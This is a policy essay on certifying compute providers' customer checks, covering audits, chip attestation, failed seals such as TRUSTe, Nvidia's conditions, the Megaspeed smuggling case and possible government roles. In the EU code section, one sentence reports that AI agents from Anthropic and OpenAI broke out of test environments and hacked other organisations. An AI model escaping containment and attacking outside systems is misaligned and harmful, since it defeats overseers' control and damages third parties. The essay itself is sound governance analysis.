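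A monitoring body could work in a similar way. The provider's contracts would tell customers that an outside auditor may read their files. The auditor would read them on the provider's own system, without making copies, and refer to customers by number in any notes. The report would contain only totals and defects, such as "38 of 40 large customers fully identified". Auditors would agree not to work for any AI developer or cloud company for a period afterwards.

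Some customers, such as defence agencies, might still refuse to let the auditor see their files. The auditor could have staff with security clearance review these files or could exclude the files from the audit, but its report should state how many files it did not see and how much compute those customers used. Otherwise a provider could hide its most doubtful customers by classing them as confidential.

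### Technical attestations

A technical attestation is a statement about a record or a machine that someone else can verify cryptographically, without trusting the provider. In 2026, the most useful kind for this purpose is a hash, which is also one of the simplest. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one letter of the file changes. Each night, the provider could send the monitoring body a hash of its allocation logs and new customer files, which would reveal nothing useful about their contents. At the audit, the body would recompute the hash from the provider's records. If the codes match, nobody has altered the records since that night. This would stop a provider from filling in missing checks the week before the audit, but it would not detect a record that was false from the start.

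An auditor could also check the identity of the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips hold a secret key from the factory, which they can use to sign a report on the chip and its built-in software. The auditor could send a fresh random number to every chip on the inventory and verify the signed replies. This would prevent the provider from claiming chips it did not have, but the auditor would also need the supplier's delivery records to detect chips left off the inventory.

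Attestations about the customer's work, such as which data it trained on, are much less mature. For now, an auditor could use chip and power readings to decide which customers to ask about, but should not pass or fail a provider based on those readings alone.

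## Who would want a certification mark, and what it would signal

A provider will put up with audits and test applications only if the mark helps it get something it wants, such as chips, loans or customers. Suppliers and lenders need a reason to trust the mark before they will offer better terms.

### When a mark carries information

A mark separates careful providers from careless ones if it costs the careless more than it is worth to them. Suppose it brings a provider $2 million a year in cheaper loans and faster chip deliveries. A careful provider already checks its customers, so it pays only for the audit, say $300,000. A careless provider must pay for the audit, spend $1 million on proper checks, and turn away customers who bring in $3 million of profit. It would be $2.3 million worse off with the mark, so it would not apply for one.

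If the auditor reads only the written policy, the careless provider can buy a good policy from a consultant and keep all its customers. Both providers then have the mark, and no one can use it to tell the careful provider from the careless one.

A lax mark can even be a bad sign. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A mark should raise an observer's confidence only if trustworthy companies are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

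P(mark | careful) > P(mark | careless)

Take 100 providers, of which 80 are careful, and compare two invented marks.

| | Strict mark | Lax mark |
|---|---|---|
| Careful providers that get it | 72 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Careless providers that get it | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Careful share of certified providers | 92% | 74% |
| Careful share of uncertified providers | 36% | 87% |

An observer should trust a provider more if it does not have the lax mark, because of what economists call adverse selection, where the companies that least deserve the mark are the ones that most want it.

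Careless providers may well want a compute mark more than careful ones do. A large cloud company can get chips and loans on its reputation, while a company set up to smuggle chips has no reputation and needs another way to win its supplier's trust. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Even after the costs of smuggling, the profit from one rack might cover the $300,000 audit.

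### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their sign-up and checkout pages. To find out whether sites with a seal behaved better, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised as a member of its advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in every web form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also installed sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competitor, BBBOnLine.

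| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

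TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. Its fees were as high as $7,999 a year, and it earned nothing from sites it rejected. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had revoked two certificates in ten years.

BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints. Edelman credits this for its better result, but the evidence is thin. Three of its 287 sites failed, compared with about seven expected at the ordinary rate, and the difference could be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, he estimates that those with the BBBOnLine seal did worse, though that could also be chance. The programme was also slow. It had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed to new applicants. Slowness would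 matter less in compute, where an assessor would have far fewer companies to examine.

TRUSTe's membership became less trustworthy over time. Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour, and on that measure none of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The founders were reputable companies that preferred a private seal to regulation. Sites with more doubtful practices joined later and benefited from the founders' reputation. A compute mark could easily decline in the same way if the hyperscalers launched it and the assessor then relaxed its standards to attract smaller members.

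TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and that some of the sites Edelman had criticised were no longer in its programme. The first point has some merit, because the seal's rules did not limit how many emails a site sent or forbid it to offer spyware, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. People could misread a compute mark in the same way, for example by assuming that a provider that verifies its customers has also kept its chips from being smuggled.

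A later case, brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2014, supports his criticism of TRUSTe's checks. According to the FTC (2015), TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing.

In theory, users should learn to ignore a worthless seal, and companies should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because some users learned slowly or not at all. The users of a compute mark would be chip makers, banks and government agencies, which have the resources to find out what an audit involved, though some have less reason than others to care whether the audit was any good.

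### Who would rely on the mark

Chip sellers have the most immediate use for a mark, because under US export rules they are now expected to hold records of a foreign data centre's customer checks. But a seller profits from the sale and mainly needs a document that satisfies the government. A lax certificate would do that as well as a strict one until officials stopped accepting it, so chip sellers could create plenty of demand for a mark without doing much to encourage strict certification.

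Companies that want chips seem willing to accept checks to get them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American seller of Nvidia systems with a hub in Malaysia. He said the company would certainly adopt Nvidia's tracking software if that helped its customers get approval. He also complained that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. A certificate that several suppliers accepted could save such customers from repeating the process.

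Lenders can lose money if the mark is wrong, so they have a better reason to want a strict one. A provider placed on a US blacklist can no longer easily buy American chips, and its customers may leave before it has repaid its loans. Landlords run a similar risk. In April 2026, Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* reported that Bridge Data Centres had removed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of smuggling chips, from its Malaysian site. Bridge was trying to double an existing loan to at least $5 billion at the time. Nothing in the report shows that the lenders asked for the removal, but a borrower in that position has good reason to avoid a suspect tenant. Since a loan lasts for years and a certificate describes the provider on a single date, a lender could require the provider to keep its mark until it had repaid the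 debt.

Insurers would also pay for a mistake, at least in principle. An insurer could charge a certified provider less for cover against legal costs or a sudden loss of business. It would probably be wary of covering harm done by a model a customer had trained, because such harm is hard to trace and could be enormous. Insurers also tend to exclude deliberate wrongdoing. So insurance might support an existing mark but seems unlikely to lead to the creation of one.

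A government that rents compute would want to know that its provider does not also serve blacklisted companies and will not lose its chip supply halfway through a contract. If it bought only from certified providers, it would create demand for the mark inside the United States, where the export rule gives chip sellers no reason to ask about customers. Governments also want to know what is happening on their own territory. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips. A public register of certified data centres would provide part of this information without Nvidia having to publish a customer list.

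AI developers are the weakest source of demand, since they have to hand over the documents. They gain some security of supply, because a developer midway through a long training run would suffer if its provider could not replace broken chips. A developer might also get through the checks faster at its second certified provider if it could reuse the evidence from the first. These benefits are small, and few developers would pay much more for them.

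### Customers who would avoid it

Some customers would go to an uncertified provider because a certified one would refuse them. Others are honest but need chips this week or do not want a potential competitor to hold their ownership records.

Chinese AI companies are the largest group with a reason to avoid certified providers, and until November 2026 much of their renting abroad was widely thought to be legal. Tom's Hardware reports that Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia, and that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, held talks about renting clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe. If the chips were B200s, 8,000 would be about 24 times the limit in the November rule.

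Such customers can be lucrative. One source told CNBC of a proposal that Moonshot pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. Tom's Hardware attributes the difference to the risk that the United States would ban such rentals. A provider that gives up these customers also has to replace them, and one Singapore provider told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States.

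A mark would therefore push customers that certified providers turn away towards uncertified providers, which could then charge more. This would not necessarily be a failure, because if chip sellers and lenders were suspicious of uncertified providers, those providers would find it harder to expand and investigators would have fewer of them to examine. But a customer with a hidden owner would do even better at a certified provider that checked badly, because the certificate would help to keep investigators away.

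### Nvidia's conditions for its partners

Nvidia's partner programme, which offers an endorsement and preferred access to chips, is the nearest working example of a mark that cloud companies will change their behaviour to get. Bloomberg reported in early November 2026 that Nvidia was requiring new partners in Southeast Asia to use the Fleet Intelligence software. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States.

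The provider installs Fleet Intelligence on its own servers, and the software sends readings on each chip's use, condition and location to an online dashboard. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs thought it would do little against smuggling as long as providers could decline to take part, a problem the new requirement partly addresses. But Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by default the provider does not have to share the location with Nvidia or the US government. Nvidia says customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

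Nvidia says the software covers just over 100,000 chips so far. Megaspeed alone imported about 136,000 in two years. Nvidia also says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, but inspectors can be fooled. US prosecutors allege that people connected with the server maker Super Micro used dummy servers to pass inspections and helped divert about $2.5 billion of equipment. A dummy server could not produce the cryptographic proof of identity that a real chip can.

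Nvidia has also reportedly cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half this year and tightened its compliance checks, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Infobae says the cut followed the largest US indictment for chip smuggling.

Nvidia's reported 51% minimum for non-Chinese customers is less formal. Nvidia's sales and regional teams told cloud companies about it verbally, according to TechRadar and Tom's Hardware, which cite the Financial Times. The rule dates from the summer of 2026, applies worldwide and covers only new deals. Accounts differ on what the 51% measures. TechRadar refers variously to revenue and services, while Infobae describes a limit on rented computing capacity. A provider that charged Chinese customers higher prices could pass the test on capacity and fail it on revenue. An assessor could not certify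 compliance until Nvidia defined the measure in writing.

The 51% rule is also much looser than current law. It would let a data centre with 20,000 H100s rent 9,800 of them to Chinese companies, about 13 times the limit in the November regulation.

Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the 51% rule, according to Tom's Hardware. In response to the report, it said US policy had long encouraged every cloud to build on American infrastructure and "to win business everywhere they can". On smuggling, it told Bloomberg that it follows the law as written and that officials are responsible for identifying suspicious buyers. It now says it is implementing the November regulation worldwide. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce its own conditions or what happens to a provider that breaks them.

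### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which started in Singapore in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and its customers have included the Chinese company Alibaba. By November 2025, it had imported about 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data summarised by Thairath Online. US officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China.

Much of the dispute is about how many chips Megaspeed has. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* relays a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres. Bloomberg also found a gap between the amount of hardware and the data-centre capacity that Megaspeed had declared. Even if all 136,000 chips were H100s, they would need around 170 megawatts at full load, and newer chips need more. When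 Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract, 68.4 megawatts became available for another tenant. This does not prove that any chips were missing, because Megaspeed had other sites, but an auditor would have asked to see those sites too.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in autumn 2026 that the company had studied all of Megaspeed's installations and "counted every one" of the chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a lie at a Senate hearing on 3 December, citing reports that the chips were turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Bloomberg had found Blackwell hardware in a data centre there, and the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had first shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer, which it did not name. Huang conceded at the hearing that smugglers had taken Nvidia's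 chips into China, but said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance with US export rules, but has not disclosed how many it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left the country. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert chips, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Megaspeed has not been convicted of anything.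 A joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments earlier in November described a criminal investigation but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

Nvidia's own vetting led it to put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after US investigators had asked Nvidia for sales records. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel added Megaspeed after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He now says the statement reflected what Nvidia's investigations had found at the time. The Malaysian landlord dropped Megaspeed ten months after Nvidia's decision,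 and the public blacklisting came 17 months after it. In the meantime, because the list was private, lenders and other suppliers had no official notice that Megaspeed's main source of chips had cut it off.

Nvidia may have had good reasons to keep quiet. Publicity could have disrupted the investigation or ruined a company that had done nothing illegal. An independent monitoring body would face the same risks if it had to announce a suspicion of smuggling. It could avoid them by treating a blocked inspection as a breach in itself. It would then record in the public register only that the provider had lost its mark for refusing access.

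The case also shows the conflict of interest when a seller vets its buyers. Megaspeed's purchases were worth billions of dollars. Jensen Huang also had a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation), and testified that he had not reported it to Nvidia's board. Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed anyway, and there is no public proof that the relationship affected its checks, but outsiders have little reason to be confident that it didn't. Conflict-of-interest rules for an independent assessor would have required anyone with such a tie to declare it and stay out of the decision.

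Nvidia is also far removed from the chips' final buyers, because it sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers. Huang told the senators that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Even a perfect count at Megaspeed's sites would have shown only where the chips were, and Nvidia would have had to examine Megaspeed's customer files to learn who was using them.

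### A supplier's conditions and an independent mark

| | Nvidia's conditions | An independent mark |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Nvidia sets them and can change them at will, sometimes verbally | A published standard |
| Subject | Where Nvidia's chips are and how much of the business is Chinese | Whether the provider knows its customers, whatever chips it uses |
| Who gains from leniency | Nvidia, which sells more chips | The assessor, if providers choose and pay it |
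| Who learns of a failure | Nvidia, and others only if it tells them | Anyone who consults the register |
| Effect of a failure | The provider may get no more chips | The provider loses the mark, which hurts only if suppliers or lenders care |

Cloud companies can hardly do without Nvidia's chips, so they have a strong reason to meet its conditions. No assessor has comparable power over them, but a chip seller could give an assessor some by making certification a condition of partner status and letting the assessor decide who qualifies. The seller would have to accept the assessor's refusals even when they cost it a large sale. Its promise to do so would be easier to believe if it published a written agreement in advance.

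Such a link would also make the mark far more attractive to smugglers. If a certificate brought preferred access to chips worth several times as much in China, some companies would assemble convincing customers and files just to get one. The assessor would need to make its checks harder to cheat as more chip sellers came to rely on them. Otherwise, the mark could attract the companies it was supposed to keep out, as TRUSTe's did.

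## Penalties and the role of government

A private monitoring body has only the powers that its members give it by contract. A member that dislikes a penalty can usually resign, so penalties work only if leaving is worse for the member than accepting them.

### What a private body can do

The mildest measure is a correction plan. The body lists what went wrong and sets a deadline, such as 30 days to trace the owners of every large customer. If the provider misses the deadline, the body can publish its findings, which warns lenders and chip sellers but exposes the body to a lawsuit if the findings are wrong. It can also suspend the mark and bar the provider from accepting new large customers in the meantime. The most severe measure is expulsion.

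Members could also agree to pay fines. American courts may refuse to enforce a contractual fine meant as punishment, so the amount would need some connection to real losses, such as the cost of a repeat audit. That would probably make it too small to deter anyone. If a provider makes $40 million in profit from a doubtful customer and the monitoring body has a one in ten chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to make keeping the customer unprofitable on average. Losing chip deliveries or a large loan could cost the provider that much, but only suppliers and lenders can impose those penalties.

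Expulsion can leave a provider with fewer duties. If its duty to check customers comes only from the membership contract, an expelled provider no longer has to identify anyone, admit auditors or report to a shared register. The monitoring body also loses the provider's fees, which gives it another reason to hesitate before expelling a large member. The contract could delay a provider's escape from the rules, though not prevent it, by requiring 12 months' notice of resignation, letting auditors finish an open investigation and obliging former members to keep their customer files for several years.

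### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no penalties. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started Responsible Care in 1989, after accidents such as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, had ruined the industry's reputation. The programme contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress.

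In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used official reports of toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others in the same line of business, allowing for size.

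Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In some of the statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership changed little. Members may also have looked worse at the start because they reported their releases more accurately. So the study gives no good reason to think the programme made members dirtier, but it also found no sign that membership helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so an association that looked only at its members' progress could easily have credited the programme.

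The association had not expelled anyone for breaking the rules. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme later added compulsory compliance and auditing, according to Chemical Processing, a trade magazine. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

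A compute code that relied on self-assessment would have the same weakness. It would also be harder to evaluate, because no public database records the customers that providers should have refused.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO can take a poor result to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of executives or a shutdown. Its ratings also affect a plant's insurance premium and coverage. When some members challenged INPO during its first five years, senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

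Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the process used by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member of INPO. The country has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but public regulation also became stricter after that accident, so the record can't be credited to INPO alone.

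INPO keeps its reports confidential, which probably makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes. But it can go to the regulator, the NRC, when a member won't cooperate. King and Lenox report that it had done so twice by the time of their study, and that in one case the NRC then inspected the plant itself and ordered a shutdown. According to an NRC description of the arrangement, the commission has a statutory duty to verify that plants follow federal rules. A utility that left INPO would still have to follow those rules.

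Insurance gives nuclear companies a direct interest in one another's conduct. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators must contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. In an opinionated blog post, Devanney argues that this made the operators one another's insurers and led them to set up INPO. He adds that an operator outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

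Compute providers could copy part of the nuclear power industry's arrangement. If 30 members each pledged $20 million to a common fund, $600 million would be available to compensate people harmed by a customer that verification failed to catch, and careful members would have a reason to complain about careless ones. But before the fund could pay, someone would have to trace the harm to a particular customer and provider, which would be much harder than noticing a reactor accident. If that rarely happened, members might treat the pledge as a formality.

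INPO may also have trouble with newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026, according to Camacho. A spokesman for one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Several of these companies have not built a reactor yet and may still join. Neoclouds resemble them in some ways, since they are young, grow quickly and did not help to write the older companies' rules.

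After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chairman of the presidential commission said the commission might recommend a similar body for oil drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### Banks before and after February 1985

A law has little effect if the government doesn't enforce it. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the Treasury had imposed about $800,000 in civil penalties on only seven institutions from 1970 through 1984. Treasury officials had known since at least 1980 that bank examiners were missing serious violations.

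On 7 February 1985, the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. Its $500,000 fine was a record, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), but came to 0.04% of the unreported sum. The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Bank in Boston Admits Currency Error* reported that Shawmut Bank, also in Boston, began examining its own records the same day and later admitted failing to report $191.2 million.

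| | Reports of large cash transactions received |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 1984 | 59,000 |
| February 1985 | 63,000 |
| April 1985 | 127,000 |
| December 1985 | 255,000 |

The Treasury opened 76 civil reviews in 1985, mostly because banks came forward after the publicity. It fined 11 institutions a total of $5.1 million that year, but the first fine came in June, after the number of reports had already doubled. The criminal conviction and the publicity therefore seem to have mattered more at first than the size of any fine. Treasury officials saw a direct link between enforcement and reporting, though GAO did not test it.

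A private body can publicise a failure but can't prosecute anyone. An industry code for compute providers might deter some violations if a prosecutor or regulator pursued one serious case and other providers believed they could be next.

More reports did not immediately improve oversight. The number waiting for processing rose from about 196,000 in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986, and the backlog was not cleared until the end of May 1986. Some of the new reports may have come from banks that only wanted to protect themselves. The Treasury office in charge of enforcement had filled two of its four authorised professional posts. A government that took over compute checks without enough staff could have the same problem.

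### Five ways to divide the work

| Design | Source of the duty to check customers | Who can penalise the provider | What happens if the provider leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary code | The membership contract | The monitoring body | It has no further duty |
| Code with liability for deception | The contract, plus the provider's public claims | The monitoring body, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) if the claims are false | It has no further duty if it stops making the claims |
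| Approved code with an accredited monitor | A contract whose terms a public authority has approved | The monitoring body, under the authority's supervision | It has no further duty unless a separate law imposes one |
| Certificate with a rebuttable presumption | A law | A public agency | The duty continues, and the provider must prove compliance another way |
| Direct licensing | A law and the terms of the licence | The licensing agency | It can no longer rent out large amounts of compute |

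A rebuttable presumption is a legal assumption that evidence can overturn. Here, an agency or court would assume that a certified provider had checked its customers properly unless a challenger proved otherwise.

The designs can be compared by how each would handle the same hypothetical mistake. A certified provider in Virginia rents 30,000 H100s to a start-up for 90 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the contract is worth $194 million, and a training run at 40% utilisation would use about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The start-up's ownership chart ends at an offshore holding company. The standard requires the provider's staff to find out who owns the holding company, but nobody asks. The owner is a Chinese AI developer that is not on any US blacklist, and the November 2026 export rule does not cover chips in Virginia. On day 60, a former employee of the start-up tells the monitoring body about the owner.

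Under a purely voluntary code, the body can demand the file, suspend the mark and insist that the provider stop serving the customer, if the contract allows it. But the remaining 30 days are worth $65 million to the provider, so if the mark saves it only a few million dollars a year, it can resign, ignore the body and finish the job. Its lenders might object, but nobody can force it to stop.

Liability for deception helps if a provider's website claims that it identifies the owners of every large customer. The FTC would have a weak case if the provider failed to do so once in an otherwise careful programme, and a much stronger one if staff routinely skipped the step. Even then, the FTC's usual remedy is an order not to mislead people again, and it can generally seek fines only if the company breaks that order or a specific rule. The provider could comply by removing the claim from its website,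 and by then the customer's training run would almost certainly have finished. Liability for deception deters providers from lying about their checks, but it also gives them a reason to keep their promises vague.

Under an approved code, the monitoring body must act on a tip that a provider missed a customer check, and must report to the public authority. If it ignores the tip because the provider pays a third of its budget, the authority can revoke its accreditation, which should make it more willing to act. The provider can still resign from the code, however, and unlike a company that leaves a European data protection code, it would then answer to no regulator for the missed check.

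A presumption would have no effect unless Congress first created a duty, such as taking reasonable steps to identify the owners of any customer above a threshold. The provider in Virginia would show its certificate, but the unfinished ownership chart should be enough for the agency to rebut the presumption. The agency could then fine the provider and, if the law allowed, order it to cut off the customer. If the start-up had instead supplied a forgery good enough to fool a careful checker, the presumption would probably protect the provider from a fine. There is a risk that a lax certifier would be selling legal protection. The law could reduce that risk by recognising only accredited assessors and denying protection to a provider that hid information from them.

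A licensing agency could have the strongest powers. It could order the provider to suspend the customer on day 60, demand the provider's records, fine it and bar it from taking new large orders. It might also have warned the provider earlier, if intelligence officers had known about the Chinese parent and been able to share the information. But the agency's inspectors could also have overlooked the holding company. Its most severe penalty, revoking the licence, would be hard to use against a hyperscaler that thousands of innocent customers depend on, so a temporary limit on new orders would be a more credible threat.

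None of the five designs would have made the hidden owner easier to find. They differ in the penalties the provider risked by not asking about ownership, and in whether anyone could stop the training run once the owner was discovered. By these measures, the biggest change is from the approved code to the presumption, because the provider's duty then no longer depends on its membership.

### The EU's code for AI models

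The EU has recently tried an approach between an approved code and a presumption. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models.

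About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list includes no major Chinese developer. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The Commission maintains that the code adds no duties to those in the Act.

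Meta still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that has not signed must report what it does to comply and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to test its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. Signatories were also expected to face smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then be treated as a non-signatory, like Meta.

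The Commission treated signatories leniently for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. More than 30 of these went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

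Companies that sign the code can still be investigated. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole code. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against them as early as December 2026, after their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

It is too early to know whether the EU code has made AI models safer. It has attracted members fairly well, since most of the leading Western developers signed it voluntarily. A compute code could also offer simpler supervision in return for membership, but only after a legislature had given someone the power to supervise providers. The EU code has no independent certifier. The AI Office monitors signatories itself, which is practical with about 20 companies but would be harder with a hundred or more compute providers.

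### What companies and critics have said

Egan and Heim favour a government-run scheme partly because it could warn officials early of major advances in AI. But officials may lack the staff and technical knowledge to run it, as the Treasury lacked staff in 1985. Egan and Heim want the Commerce Department to draw on expertise elsewhere in the government, and expect officials to learn more about AI by running the scheme. Accredited private assessors could also do the routine file reviews, leaving officials to deal with serious cases.

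Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in 2023 for customer checks modelled on those of banks. A year later the company objected to parts of the Commerce Department's proposal for cloud providers and wanted the department to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The two positions are compatible, because the proposal went far beyond frontier AI. Its definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) included services that speed up websites or look up internet addresses (Slack, Duffy and colleagues, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*).

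Several business groups doubted that the checks would work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that they depended on criminals telling the truth about their identities, which criminals can easily falsify or hide. This argument is persuasive for someone renting one server with a stolen credit card. A customer who wants 30,000 chips has to negotiate for weeks and pay a nine-figure sum, which makes lying harder, but the hidden parent company in the Virginia case shows that it is still possible.

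Amazon warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign clouds or to less secure machines of their own (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). ITIF, a technology think tank, also predicted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that American providers would become less competitive. That is a serious problem for any rule that binds only American companies. An industry code could enrol foreign providers too, and many of them have needed customer records since November 2026 anyway to buy American chips. But a code can't bring in those that profit from staying out.

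The civil-liberties objections concern what happens to customer data. The Global Network Initiative warned in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* that large stores of customer information would attract government demands and hackers. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, supported the aim of stopping foreign cyberattacks but objected to reporting subscriber information. The CCIA (2024), a trade association, argued in a joint letter that reports on large AI models would undermine trust in American providers.

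A scheme limited to a few dozen customers per provider would hold far less data, and auditors could read the files without copying them. This answers much of the objection about scale, but a government could still use a legal order to get the remaining files. The code should at least require providers to tell customers about such orders when the law permits.

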